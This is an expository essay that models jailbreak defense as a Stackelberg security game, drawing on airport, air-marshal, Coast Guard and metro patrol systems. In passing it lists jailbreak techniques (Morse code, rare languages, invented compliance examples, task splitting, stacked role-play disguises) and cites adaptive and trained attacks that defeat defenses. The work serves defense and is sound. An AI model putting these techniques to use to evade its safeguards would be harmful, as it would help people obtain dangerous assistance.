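# Modeling the Jailbreaker as a Bounded-Rational Follower: What Stackelberg Security Games Offer Language Model Defense

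## Security games and how they map onto jailbreaking

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a large language model to give help its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for building a weapon. This safety training comes after the model has learned language from a large body of text, and it teaches the model to turn down or redirect harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. People have found many ways around it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, lists several: writing the request in Morse code, translating it into a language that is rare in the training data, opening the prompt with invented examples of a model complying, and splitting a harmful task into steps that each look innocent.

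Developers respond with adversarial training, in which they construct attacks like these and train the model to handle them properly. The method needs specific examples of failure, which is why the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the result as a "cat and mouse" game of new attacks and new patches. Developers also have to choose the examples. They might use prompts copied from internet forums or the output of an optimization program, and the training prepares the model for attackers who use the same source. By choosing, the developer adopts an attacker model, which is a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, options, information, budget and way of choosing, even if nobody writes it down.

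Researchers who do specify what the attacker knows and can do disagree. *AISA* (2026), a defense paper, assumes an attacker with enough computing power to optimize prompts on a freely available model but no knowledge of the target's defense, and adds that the most common attacker writes a prompt or copies one. *DoubtProbe* (2026), another defense paper, assumes the attacker can only enter text and read the final answer. In *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak robustness, some attackers have full access to the model's internals, and all of them want to spend as little effort as possible. The number of attempts an attacker gets matters just as much. According to the *International AI Safety Report*'s Second Key Update (2025), sophisticated attackers given ten attempts still get past safeguards about half the time.

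Airport police, air marshals and park rangers faced this problem before language model developers did. They have too few people to watch every place, and their opponents may be watching them. Since 2006, researchers have used a branch of game theory to help these defenders plan, and its vocabulary applies to language models well enough to be useful.

### Why it pays to commit first

In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the other, the follower, observes it and then responds. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, uses a small game to show why going first can help. Each cell gives the leader's payoff, then the follower's.

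| | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader plays Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players move at once, the leader plays Up, which is better for it whatever the follower does. The follower anticipates this and plays Left, so the leader gets 1. If the leader instead commits to Down, the follower's best response, meaning the action with the highest expected payoff against the leader's strategy, becomes Right, and the leader gets 2. The commitment must be binding, because otherwise the leader would want to switch to Up, and the follower knows it.

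The leader can do better still with a mixed strategy, which is a set of probabilities over actions. If she commits to playing Down 51% of the time and Up 49%, Right is still narrowly the follower's best response, and she now averages 2.49. This depends on the follower seeing the probabilities but not the action she draws. If he also saw the action before responding, randomizing would gain the leader nothing over her best fixed action.

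### Two targets and one guard

A security game is a Stackelberg game in which a defender spreads limited protection over a set of targets and an attacker chooses which one to attack. Sinha, Fang and colleagues (2018), in *Stackelberg Security Games*, give the standard form. The defender's mixed strategy produces a coverage $c_t$ for each target $t$, the probability that the target has protection when the attack comes. If the attacker chooses $t$, the defender expects

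$$U_d(t) = c_t\,U_d^{c}(t) + (1-c_t)\,U_d^{u}(t),$$

where $U_d^{c}$ is the defender's payoff when the target is covered and $U_d^{u}$ the payoff when it is uncovered. The attacker's expected payoff has the same form. The only restriction on payoffs is that the defender always prefers the attacked target to be covered, and the attacker always prefers it uncovered.

In a simple security game, one guard protects two targets, worth 4 and 1. The guard stands at the first target with probability $c$ and at the second with probability $1-c$. The attacker gains the value of the target they attack if it is unguarded and nothing otherwise, and the defender loses whatever the attacker gains. On average, attacking the first target is worth $4(1-c)$ and attacking the second is worth $c$, because the second is unguarded when the guard is at the first.

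The obvious plan is to leave the guard at the valuable target all the time. The attacker then takes the other one and the defender loses 1. Tossing a fair coin is worse, since the attacker goes for the first target and gains 2 on average. The best plan makes the two attacks equally attractive:

$$4(1-c) = c \quad\Rightarrow\quad c = 0.8.$$

An attack on either target is now worth 0.8, so the defender loses 0.8 instead of 1. Each percentage point of coverage below 80% at the first target adds 0.04 to the defender's loss, while each point above it adds only 0.01, so a defender unsure of the numbers should err towards covering the more valuable target.

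The benefit of randomizing depends on keeping the daily draw secret. An attacker who can see where the guard is standing will always hit the empty target, gaining 1 on 80% of days and 4 on the other 20%, for an average of 1.6. Against that attacker, the defender should go back to always guarding the first target.

With more targets, the best strategy may leave some unprotected. An, Kiekintveld and Jiang, in *Stackelberg Games with Applications to Security*, work through an example with one air marshal and four flights worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 to an attacker. They add coverage to the most attractive flight until it is no better than the second, then to both until they match the third, and then to all three until none remains. The marshal boards these three flights with probabilities of about 0.54, 0.38 and 0.08. The fourth gets no coverage because an attacker can expect about 1.85 from any of the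 first three but only 1 from the fourth, even when it is unguarded.

These planners usually compute the strong Stackelberg equilibrium. The defender picks the best possible commitment, assuming that the attacker best-responds and breaks ties between targets in the defender's favor. The tie-breaking assumption makes no difference in the two-target game, because the defender's expected loss is 0.8 for either attack. It matters if a successful attack on the second target is still worth 1 to the attacker but means a loss of 3 for the defender. At $c = 0.8$ the attacker is still indifferent, and the equilibrium assumes an attack on the first target, where the defender's expected loss is 0.8, rather than the second, where it is 2.4.

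Theorists usually defend the tie-breaking assumption by noting that the defender can adjust the strategy slightly. At $c = 0.79$ the first target is strictly better for the attacker, and the defender loses 0.84. This works only if the attacker notices a difference of 0.05. In *Beyond Best Response*, Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026) calculated how much the assumption overstates the defender's payoff in two simulated computer networks, by letting the attacker split ties evenly instead. The overstatement was about half a point in one network and about seventeen points in the other, where the defender loses between 63 and 92 depending on which of the tied targets is attacked.

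### The same game with a language model

The developer is the leader because it trains and releases a model that the jailbreaker can study before deciding what to try.

| Security game | Language model | Where the fit is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | The developer | Several teams and outside vendors may share the defense |
| Follower | The jailbreaker | There are many, with different skills and aims |
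| Commitment | The released model and its filters | The developer can update them later |
| Targets | Areas of harm, or families of attack | Nobody has a complete list |
| Guards | Training effort, model capacity, review staff, tolerance for over-refusal | Some defenses protect many targets at once |
| Mixed strategy | How the developer divides that effort | Effort is a division of work, and only partly a lottery |
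| Coverage | The chance that the model refuses an attack of a given kind | The developer has to measure it |
| Payoffs | Harm done, and usefulness to the attacker | Both are guesses |

Researchers have built games roughly like this, though they differ in where they place the leader's move. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (Han and Zhu, 2025) sets the game inside a single conversation. On each turn the defender commits to accepting, rejecting or redirecting, and the attacker sees the reply and writes the next prompt. A jailbreak scores +1 for the attacker and −1 for the defender, and every other ending scores 0 for both. Unlike a one-turn model, this game accounts for polite redirections that look safe but still give the attacker material for the next prompt.

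Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, move the commitment back to the budget meeting. Their defender pays for automated testing, human red teaming (hiring people to attack the system and report what they find) and incident response. The attacker observes those capabilities and chooses how hard to search for a flaw. Let $m$ be the rate at which the defender finds and fixes a flaw before anyone exploits it, and $\mu$ the rate of repair after someone has. Let $v$ be what a working exploit earns the attacker per unit of time, $r$ the attacker's rate of discovery per unit of effort, and $c_A$ the cost of that effort. The attacker's best response is to give up entirely when

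$$m\mu \;\geq\; \frac{vr}{c_A}.$$

Because the two rates multiply, doubling the speed of repair halves the rate of advance discovery needed for deterrence. Deterrence can still cost more than the harm it prevents, in which case the defender's best plan leaves some attacks worthwhile for the attacker. The main difference from the airport case is that a developer can pay for more protection, with no fixed limit, whereas a police chief has a set number of officers each week.

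### What plays the part of the guards

Among a developer's scarce resources, skilled effort most resembles a guard. An engineer who spends this month collecting Morse code attacks is not collecting Swahili ones. Human reviewers are scarce in the same way. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing developers' safeguards, Davies reports that every system tested eventually broke, but that the time needed to break some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. Scores on capability benchmarks explained little of the difference in resistance between models (an R² of 0.097), and Davies credits engineering investment for the gains. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that over 1,700 hours of red teaming and 198,000 attempts turned up one high-risk vulnerability in the company's latest filters.

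Model capacity and computing power are also limited, but they are less like guards. Anthropic's classifiers are separate programs that screen conversations for dangerous content, and a filter that screens all traffic covers every target at once. The first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% and raised computing costs by 23.7%. The next version raises them by only about 1% and withstands attacks better. Rearranging a fixed number of guards would not produce such an improvement. Other defenses can reduce the model's abilities. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 of them on six open models and found that most lowered accuracy on ordinary tasks, particularly questions about health and law.

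Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, is the hardest of these limits to characterize. It can behave like a budget, because reducing one kind of error can increase another, just as moving a guard to one target leaves another exposed. One of the 11 defenses, Self-Defend, has the model reflect on a request before answering it. On Google's Gemma-2-9B, it cut the share of unsafe requests that the model accepted from 11% to zero, but the model then refused outright more than half of a set of safe questions that contained alarming words.

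This tradeoff disappears, however, when comparing different models. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, measured how often 21 open-weight models (models anyone can download) refused harmless prompts and how often they complied harmfully with toxic ones. They found almost no correlation between the two (−0.032). On one benchmark, Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.8% of harmless prompts and complied harmfully with 0.16% of toxic ones, while Airavata-7B refused 40.7% and complied harmfully with 11.7%. The Self-Defend result is a better guide to what happens when developers make their own model more cautious, but the comparison across models shows that some training methods give far more protection than others for the same rate of refusing harmless prompts. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, reduced such refusals by training a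 model to explore the harmful reading of a request in its reasoning before it gives a safe answer.

So a developer, like a police chief, faces limits and has to choose where to put effort. But the rule that total coverage cannot exceed the number of guards $R$, $\sum_t c_t \leq R$, has no exact counterpart in jailbreaking. Any such constraint written into a model of jailbreaking will probably be out of date within a year.

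### Where the mapping is loose

An airport has a known number of terminals, but nobody can list every prompt that might jailbreak a model, and Han and Zhu concede that this makes their full game intractable. Treating families of attacks as the targets helps a great deal. Majumdar and Chavan give formulas for the simplest case, in which each round of testing picks one attack at random from a fixed collection. With 100 attacks and a separate repair for each, testers need about 519 rounds on average to find and fix them all. If the same 100 attacks fall into 10 equal families and one repair fixes a whole family, testers need about 29. This gain depends on each repair covering its whole family and on later updates not undoing it. New families also keep appearing, for example when a model becomes able to read longer inputs. Majumdar and Chavan show that on an unlimited attack surface, a persistent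 defender can eventually cover any particular attack yet never reach a point where all attacks are covered.

Coverage is less certain for a model. The police chief knows that the guard stands at the first target 80% of the time because the chief wrote the schedule. A developer who believes that a model refuses 80% of role-play attacks has estimated that rate from a sample someone chose, and the attacker may use attacks outside it.

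Payoffs are uncertain in both settings. Sinha and colleagues state that the parameters of a game model "are never known with certainty", and An and colleagues ask how a planner should weigh casualties against economic cost or the symbolic value of a landmark. With jailbreaks, even success is hard to define. Scoring every jailbreak as +1 treats a rude limerick and a nerve agent recipe as equally serious. A jailbreak can also make the model less capable, which reduces the payoff for an attacker who wants expert help. Anthropic found that some techniques for evading its filters lowered the model's score on a test of PhD-level science from 74% to as low as 32%. The developer's loss also need not equal the attacker's gain, since a prankster's screenshot may harm a company more than it benefits the prankster.

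The basic security game leaves out people who aren't attacking, although some applications come close to needing them. An and colleagues describe fare inspection on the Los Angeles Metro, where about 6% of some 300,000 daily riders had not paid. Inspecting an honest rider takes a few seconds and the rider travels on, but a harmless user whose request the model refuses gets nothing. The first version of Anthropic's filters added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on harmless queries, or 3,800 extra refusals per million. The new version refuses about 500 per million. A faithful model of jailbreaking has to count each of these refusals against the defender, so the best defense depends on how rare attackers are as well as on how they behave.

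### Three ways to specify the attacker

The developer still has to decide what to assume about how the follower chooses, and there are three main positions. One is to plan for the strongest attacker, who sees the defense and best-responds to it. When the attacker's gain is the defender's loss, as Conitzer notes, this gives the same answer as the maximin strategy, the one with the best guaranteed result. In the two-target game that is $c = 0.8$, and the defender never loses more than 0.8 on average. Another position is to model how attackers really choose, usually with some version of quantal response, a rule under which better options are likelier but not certain, and to optimize against that. If the attacker picks a target by tossing a coin, the guard should always stay at the first target, for an average loss of 0.5, but a best-responding attacker would raise that loss to 1. The third position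 is to use a prediction but limit the loss if it is wrong. *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (De Nittis and Trovò, 2018) describes an algorithm that caps what the defender loses from an unexpected choice at a fixed multiple of what the attacker gives up by making it. A cruder hedge is to set $c = 0.9$, which loses an average of 0.65 against the coin-tosser and 0.9 against the best responder. With these numbers, always guarding the first target beats the maximin strategy on average once more than 40% of attackers are coin-tossers, so the choice between them depends on a percentage that the developer would have to learn from evidence about real attackers.

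## How deployed security games described the attacker

Between 2007 and 2012, a research group at the University of Southern California built five scheduling programs for American security agencies, all based on Stackelberg games. ARMOR placed checkpoints at Los Angeles airport, IRIS put air marshals on flights, GUARDS divided staff among airport security tasks, PROTECT planned Coast Guard patrols, and TRUSTS sent fare inspectors onto the Los Angeles Metro. An, Ordóñez and colleagues (2013) reported in *A Deployed Quantal Response-Based Patrol Planning System for the U.S. Coast Guard* that the airport police, the air marshals and the Coast Guard in Boston were using their programs, while the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) was still evaluating GUARDS. For each program, the designers and the agency had to agree on who might attack, what the attackers wanted and how well they would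 choose.

### ARMOR: several types of attacker

Los Angeles International Airport has eight terminals and several roads leading in, and its police cannot watch them all. They used to rotate their vehicle checkpoints with small random changes. But they never used the same road two days in a row, and an observer could have learned that. The police began using ARMOR for the checkpoints in August 2007 and for the routes of bomb-sniffing dogs that November.

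With ARMOR, the police commit to a probability for each combination of roads where they could set up checkpoints. In *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security*, Pita, Jain and colleagues give an example with three roads and two checkpoints. The program might assign a probability of 70% to roads A and B, 15% to A and C, and 15% to B and C, then draw one combination for each time slot. The largest game, used for dog patrols, had 784 combinations.

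The police named uncertainty about the attacker as a major problem, so the designers allowed for several types, such as terrorists, smugglers and petty criminals. Each type has its own payoffs, and the police know only how likely each type is. Let $p_k$ be the probability of type $k$, and let $t_k(c)$ be the target that type $k$ likes best when the coverage is $c$. The defender chooses the coverage that maximizes

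$$\sum_k p_k\,U_d^{k}\big(t_k(c)\big),$$

where $U_d^{k}(t)$ is the defender's expected payoff when type $k$ attacks target $t$. An attacker can also stay away. The police wanted at least four types, and the number they actually used is secret.

Jain, Tsai and colleagues (2010), in *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police*, give an example with a 20% chance of a well-financed, hard-core attacker and an 80% chance of an amateur. The amateur does less damage but chooses a target just as well. Both types know the coverage probabilities exactly and best-respond to them.

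Nobody can say with confidence what share of attackers are amateurs, but the exact share may matter little. In the game with one guard and two targets worth 4 and 1, some attackers might be thieves, who gain 1 from either target if it is unguarded and cause the defender an equal loss. The guard's best coverage of the first target is 50% against thieves alone and 80% against the original attackers alone. With a mixture, it stays at 80% as long as thieves make up less than four fifths of attackers, and beyond that point it drops straight to 50%. Pita and colleagues found something similar in a version of ARMOR with two attacker types, where the checkpoint probabilities did not change as one type's share went from 10% to 90%. The planner still has to think of the right types, because adjusting the shares does nothing about a type missing from the list.

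The police and other experts supplied the payoffs. Jain and colleagues note that the ideal source would be the attackers themselves, which is impossible in practice. The experts considered the damage an attacker could do using each road, the attacker's capability, and the chance that a checkpoint would catch the attacker, which falls when traffic is heavy. The game is not zero-sum, meaning that the attacker's gain need not equal the defender's loss. For example, a terrorist caught at a checkpoint may still value the publicity.

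Officers could override the schedule by forcing a checkpoint, forbidding one, or requiring at least one within a set of hours. In the three-road example, forbidding road C means the checkpoints are always on A and B. Frequent overrides would undo the randomization, so the program warned officers when they forced an unlikely combination or forbade a likely one. Officers rarely used the feature, according to Pita, Bellamane and colleagues in *Security Applications*, but having it helped the police trust the program.

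### IRIS: an attacker without a timetable

The Federal Air Marshal Service began piloting IRIS in October 2009. The targets are flights. The service commits to a probability for each tour, which is a sequence of flights that a marshal can take, ending in the marshal's home city. Tsai, Rathi and colleagues describe the followers in *IRIS* simply as terrorists who observe the coverage and attack one flight.

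Tsai and colleagues rejected the shortcut of treating each tour as a single target, because attackers do not have to fly in tours. To put numbers on their example, suppose that flights A and B are each worth 5 to an attacker, C is worth 9 and D is worth 1, and that one marshal can fly either A and B or C and D. Both pairs are worth 10, so a planner who expects attackers to choose between pairs will split the marshal's time evenly. An attacker who goes straight for C then gains 4.5 on average. Putting the marshal on C and D about 64% of the time makes A, B and C equally attractive and lowers that gain to 3.2. A language model developer would make the same mistake if it sorted harms into categories that suit its review teams and then assumed that jailbreakers choose among them.

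There were also too many flights to ask experts for every payoff. One week of service to a single region included 2,571 flights with four payoffs each, or 10,284 numbers. The designers instead asked experts to rate attributes that many flights share, using a standard method that divides terrorism risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence. This took 114 numbers, regardless of how many flights there were. A confidential formula combined these ratings with facts about each flight from databases, such as its route and number of passengers. Experts still decided how much each fact should matter.

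### GUARDS: an attacker who plans around the checks

The TSA protects more than 400 airports and can choose among hundreds of security activities, including perimeter patrols and the screening of cargo and employees, but it cannot run them all at once. An airport using the GUARDS program commits to probabilities over which activities to run in which areas. In 2011, Pita, Tambe and colleagues reported in *GUARDS* that one undisclosed airport was testing the program.

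In ARMOR and IRIS the attacker chooses only where to strike. Here the attacker also chooses how, and a list of every possible weapon and route would be too long. The designers therefore described each method of attack by the security activities it avoids. A suitcase bomb might avoid passenger screening, for example. Avoiding more activities takes the attacker more time and resources.

One of their examples has an area with two interchangeable security activities and enough staff to run one of them. If the staff always run the same one, the attacker plans around it every time, gaining 3 while the defender loses 8. If the staff choose at random, the attacker's plan works only half the time, so the attacker averages 0 and the defender's average loss falls to 2. The attacker already knows that the staff protect this area but must not learn in advance which activity they will run.

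The designers compared this approach with a simpler one, in which each area has a single threat that becomes less likely to succeed as staff add activities. A planner using the simpler model adds activities in order of effectiveness, which makes the choice predictable. In 20 randomly generated games, only the plans that allowed for an attacker avoiding specific checks earned the defender a positive average payoff. The simulated attackers could avoid checks in every game, so this result measures how much a defender loses by overlooking that ability in attackers who have it. Jailbreakers plainly have it, as when someone translates a forbidden request into a rare language to avoid a check that works mainly in English.

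TSA headquarters wrote a questionnaire, each airport answered it, and a formula turned the answers into payoffs for the defender and the attacker. The questions were concrete, such as how many people an attack in an area might kill and whether the area has access control. Pita and colleagues avoided asking for payoffs directly because an agency asked to rate successful attacks on five areas might answer −10 for itself and 10 for the attacker every time, which wouldn't help in deciding where to put staff.

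### PROTECT: an attacker who makes mistakes

The Coast Guard began using PROTECT in the Port of Boston in April 2011. In the game, the Coast Guard commits to a probability for each possible boat patrol. A patrol starts and ends at the base and visits some of nine areas. The crew carries out an activity at each area it visits, and longer activities are more likely to catch an attacker. The attacker picks one target, such as a piece of critical infrastructure. A contracted risk analysis company set the payoffs based on economic damage, injuries and deaths. The designers made the game zero-sum for simplicity, although they thought the real payoffs probably were not.

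ARMOR, IRIS and GUARDS assume an attacker who best-responds. PROTECT assumes one who follows quantal response and so sometimes picks a target other than the best. An and colleagues believed PROTECT was the first use of quantal response in a real security operation.

They made the change largely because of an experiment. Participants played an online game in which they chose one of eight gates to attack while three guards protected some of the gates. They saw the exact probability of a guard at each gate and all the points they could win or lose, each worth 10 cents. The researchers used seven sets of payoffs and compared five ways of placing the guards, with 40 people attacking each arrangement. Guards placed by assuming quantal response did better than guards placed against a perfectly rational attacker in all seven cases, and the difference was statistically significant in five. They also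 did at least as well as guards placed using three other models of human error.

Participants knew the probabilities exactly, so their mistakes came from how they chose, not from poor surveillance. This is good evidence that people don't best-respond even with full information, but weaker evidence about terrorists, who may spend months planning a single attack and have far more at stake than a few dollars. The Coast Guard had its own doubts about perfect rationality, however. Shieh, An and colleagues report in *PROTECT in the Ports of Boston, New York and Beyond* that the change also followed advice from Coast Guard headquarters and from a team of its staff who play attackers.

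### Choosing λ without attack data

Quantal response requires a value for the rationality parameter λ, which ranges from zero (random choice) to infinity (best response). Modelers usually fit λ to past choices, but they had no such data for Boston because the Coast Guard had no documented reports of illicit activity in the port before PROTECT.

Coast Guard experts first ruled out both extremes of λ, an attacker who picks targets at random and one who never errs. The designers then examined how attacks would be distributed at different values, using Boston's payoffs, which ran from −5 to 10 for the attacker. At λ = 0.5, attacks were spread almost evenly over the targets, while at λ = 4 nearly all fell on one. Experts on terrorist behavior advised using a broad range, and the team settled on 0.5 to 4.

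If one target is worth one point more to the attacker than another, an attacker with λ = 0.5 is about 1.6 times as likely to choose it. The ratio is about 4.5 with λ = 1.5 and about 55 with λ = 4. The experts' range therefore included attackers who differ greatly in how consistently they choose the target worth more to them.

To pick a single value, the designers took a sample $\Lambda$ of values from the range. For each candidate $\lambda$ they computed the best coverage against it, $c_\lambda$, and then worked out how that coverage would do against attackers with every other value $\lambda'$. They chose the candidate with the highest average:

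$$\lambda^{*} = \arg\max_{\lambda}\; \frac{1}{|\Lambda|}\sum_{\lambda' \in \Lambda} U_d(c_\lambda, \lambda').$$

Here $U_d(c_\lambda, \lambda')$ is the defender's expected payoff when the coverage is $c_\lambda$ and the attacker's true parameter is $\lambda'$. The answer was 1.5.

So 1.5 is the planning assumption that works best on average if every value from 0.5 to 4 is equally likely, not an estimate of how rational terrorists are. Nobody had evidence that those values are equally likely. The value also depends on the units of the payoffs. If the analysts had scored everything on a scale twice as large, 0.75 would describe the same behavior, so 1.5 can't be carried over to another port, or to jailbreaking, without rescaling. Shieh and colleagues called the choice of λ "a complex issue" and left it for future work.

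### What the robustness simulations compared

The designers had little evidence for their value of λ, so they tested what would happen if it was wrong. They simulated attackers with λ from 0 to 6 and compared four defenses: PROTECT's coverage, computed for λ = 1.5; the coverage for a perfectly rational attacker, which in a zero-sum game is the maximin strategy; patrols chosen uniformly at random; and the best coverage against an attacker who picks targets at random.

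The last two did well against attackers with λ = 0 but quickly got worse as λ rose. PROTECT's coverage beat the maximin strategy for every λ from 0.5 to 4. It could not beat maximin against every attacker, because maximin is by definition the best strategy against an attacker who never errs.

The designers then added three kinds of error, averaging over 200 random samples each time.

| What goes wrong | How they simulated it | Effect on PROTECT's coverage | Effect on the maximin strategy |
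|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker misjudges coverage | Perceived coverage is off by up to 10 or 20 percentage points | Defender does better | Little change, or slightly worse |
| Crews miss part of a patrol | Actual coverage is off by up to 10 or 20 points | Defender does worse | Defender does worse still |
| The analysts misjudge what the attacker wants | Random noise in the attacker's payoffs, with a standard deviation of 1 or 1.5 | Defender does better | Defender does better |

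PROTECT's coverage performed better in all three tests, and its advantage grew when crews made larger errors. The maximin strategy is fragile because it makes several targets equally attractive. When crews fall short, at least one of those targets is likely to get less protection than planned, which gives the attacker a better option. PROTECT's coverage usually has only one worst target, so a random shortfall is less likely to matter.

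The game with one guard and two targets shows the same weakness, even against an attacker who never errs. The maximin plan, 80% coverage of the first target, loses 0.8 if the guard follows it exactly. If actual coverage can be anywhere from 70% to 90%, and the attacker sees it, the average loss rises to 0.925. With the same variation around a plan for 90% coverage, the average loss is 0.9.

In a zero-sum game, the target the attacker likes best is also the worst one for the defender. Errors in the attacker's payoffs benefit the defender because an attacker who wants something slightly different will sometimes choose a less harmful target.

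These simulations are good evidence that PROTECT did not depend on getting λ exactly right. They are weaker evidence that quantal response was the right model, because every simulated attacker followed it. The simulations did not include an attacker who always struck the most famous landmark, or one who copied the last successful attack elsewhere.

### TRUSTS: thousands of petty offenders

The Los Angeles Metro has no turnstiles on the lines that TRUSTS covers, and fare evasion costs it an estimated $5.6 million a year. The county sheriff's department inspects tickets on trains and in stations, and it commits to a probability for each possible patrol to maximize total revenue from tickets and fines. It began test patrols in January 2012.

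In *TRUSTS*, Yin, Jiang and colleagues model each rider as a follower who decides whether to buy a ticket. They define a rider's type by where and when the rider boards and where the rider gets off, which gives about 20,000 to 47,000 types on each line. A ticket cost $1.50 and the designers set the fine at $100, so a rider who cares only about money should evade whenever the chance of inspection is below 1.5%. The payoffs came from the fare and the fine rather than from a panel of experts, and the game is zero-sum because the government receives whatever a rider pays.

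Although PROTECT was already in use, Yin and colleagues went back to assuming perfect rationality. In their model, riders know the chance of inspection exactly and choose whatever costs less on average. They argued that most riders can learn the odds from experience, because more than 82% travel at least three days a week.

Riders probably don't know their chance of inspection as precisely as the model requires. In simulations of the Red Line, 45% to 50% of riders faced an expected fine between $1.30 and $1.70, which means a 1.3% to 1.7% chance of inspection. A commuter who makes 500 trips a year would meet an inspector 6.5 times on average at the lower rate and 8.5 times at the higher one. Luck alone changes the yearly count by more than this difference. About half the riders would therefore be unable to tell whether buying a ticket or risking the fine was cheaper, and would probably decide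 by habit or conscience.

The designers had better data on riders than on any earlier attacker, but the data covered only their travel. The designers used hourly counts of people entering and leaving stations to estimate how many made each trip. They assumed potential evaders were spread evenly among all riders, even though they mention anecdotal reports that evaders might be a majority on some lines.

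### What came from experts and what came from data

| | Attackers | How they choose | Source of payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARMOR | Several types, from petty criminals to terrorists | Best response | Police and other experts |
| IRIS | Terrorists who attack one flight | Best response | Expert ratings combined with flight data |
| GUARDS | An attacker who picks an area and a way around its checks | Best response | A questionnaire that each airport answers |
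| PROTECT | An attacker who picks one target in a port | Quantal response, λ = 1.5 | Risk analysts under contract |
| TRUSTS | Tens of thousands of types of rider | Best response | The fare and the fine |

As designers gained experience, they lowered the attacker's assumed skill only once, for PROTECT, and then raised it for TRUSTS. Their assumptions about what the attacker knows hardly changed. In every system the planner assumes that attackers have learned the true coverage probabilities. PROTECT's designers relaxed this assumption only in simulations, after they had chosen the strategy.

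None of the five systems began with a model fitted to real attacks. The designers had data on passengers, flights and traffic, but experts supplied the types of attacker, the payoffs and the range for λ, except in TRUSTS, where the offense was common and petty enough to have a price. If jailbreaking follows the same pattern, a developer will have plenty of evidence about people who want a rude joke but very little about the few who want a nerve agent. For those few, it will have to rely on expert judgment, as the Coast Guard did, and check how much protection is lost if the experts are wrong.

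## The case for defending against the strongest attacker

A developer with no data on its most dangerous attackers can assume that they never make a mistake, rather than guess how well they choose their attacks. Cryptographers already work this way, calling a system secure only if it withstands an attacker who knows its design and has a great deal of computing power. There are good arguments for treating jailbreakers the same way, and researchers have built defenses on the idea, but the guarantee depends on conditions that a language model may not meet.

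### Why a plan for the best attacker covers the rest

The guarantee comes from the maximin strategy. If $U_d(c,t)$ is the defender's expected payoff when the coverage is $c$ and the attacker chooses target $t$, the defender can be sure of getting at least

$$\max_{c}\,\min_{t}\,U_d(c,t).$$

The minimum covers everything the attacker could do, including foolish choices, so an attacker who tosses a coin or copies an old plot cannot leave the defender worse off than that minimum. In the game with one guard and two targets, the defender's worst case is an average loss of 0.8.

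In a zero-sum game, the defender gives up nothing against a skilled attacker by planning this way. As Conitzer recounts, von Neumann proved in 1928 that the attacker has a strategy that holds the defender to exactly the value this plan guarantees. The plan also needs little information, because the defender doesn't have to choose λ or estimate the share of amateurs. Nor does it matter whether the attacker watches the defense first. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues point out in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) that the same strategies are optimal in a zero-sum game when both players move at once.

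Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply the argument to jailbreaks in *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills*. Their attacker disguises a harmful aim with one or more techniques, such as role-play, and the defender divides a limited budget among combinations of aims and techniques. A best-responding attacker always uses the combination the defense handles worst. Wu and colleagues prove that an attacker who sticks to one technique, or searches for a good one by trial and error, can do no better. A defense designed for the best responder therefore does at least as well against these other attackers.

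That margin can be far larger than anyone needs. Suppose attackers can disguise an aim in $N$ ways, the defender's budget allows full protection against $B$ pairings of an aim with a disguise, and protection against one disguise does nothing against another. The defender's best plan is to use the whole budget on the attackers' most common aim, which still stops only a fraction $B/N$ of attempts at that aim. With 20 techniques and a budget of 10, the defender stops half of those attempts if attackers use one technique at a time. Attackers can combine two techniques in 190 ways and three in 1,140, so the fraction falls to about 5% for pairs and under 1% for triples.

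Training against one disguise can help against others, which the general version of the model allows for, and combining disguises can make the language model's answer worse. These figures are therefore not a forecast, and developers need not give up because of them. Wu and colleagues suggest misleading attackers about which techniques work, for example by accepting a malicious request and returning something useless. That may be a good idea, but it only works on an attacker who is fooled, and the strongest attacker would not be.

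### Copying and adapting

Many unskilled attackers who share their results can be as dangerous as one skilled attacker. A terrorist who finds a gap in an airport's patrols can use it once or twice, but a jailbreak is text that anyone can paste. If 1,000 people each have an independent 0.5% chance of finding a jailbreak that works, there is a 99.3% chance that at least one of them will, and the others can then use it without any skill.

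Attack methods also carry over between models. In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker model to rewrite harmful requests so that a small open model would answer them. Its rewrites also worked better than an untrained attacker's against other companies' models. On 600 requests, training raised the success rate from 25% to 36% on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and from 25% to 31% on Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash.

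But sharing also hurts attackers, because the developer can read the same forums and a widely copied prompt is the easiest kind to block. The argument from copying is strongest for the days before a patch and for groups that share in private.

Attackers can also study whatever the developer releases. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that attackers who adapted to each defense defeated all 12 defenses tested, although the original evaluations of most had found almost no successful attacks. They deliberately gave their attackers large computing budgets to test whether a defense works, not how long it takes to break. In their view, a defense that can be broken with a day of computation on a cluster of processors is not secure in the cryptographer's sense. A developer might still find such a defense useful, since most people seeking mildly prohibited content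 will not rent a cluster.

### When the attacker's gain is not the defender's loss

The guarantee for weaker attackers depends on the game being zero-sum. It fails if, in the two-target game, the defender loses 3 from a successful attack on the second target but the attacker gains only 1. In the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, the attacker chooses the first target. An attacker who instead picks the second, out of indifference or clumsiness, does three times as much damage as the defender planned for.

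| Plan | Coverage of the first target | Loss if the attacker picks the first | Loss if the attacker picks the second | The attacker's preference for the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume a perfect attacker | 80% | 0.80 | 2.40 | 0 |
| Allow for errors of up to 0.5 | 70% | 1.20 | 2.10 | 0.5 |
| Maximin | 57% | 1.71 | 1.71 | 1.14 |

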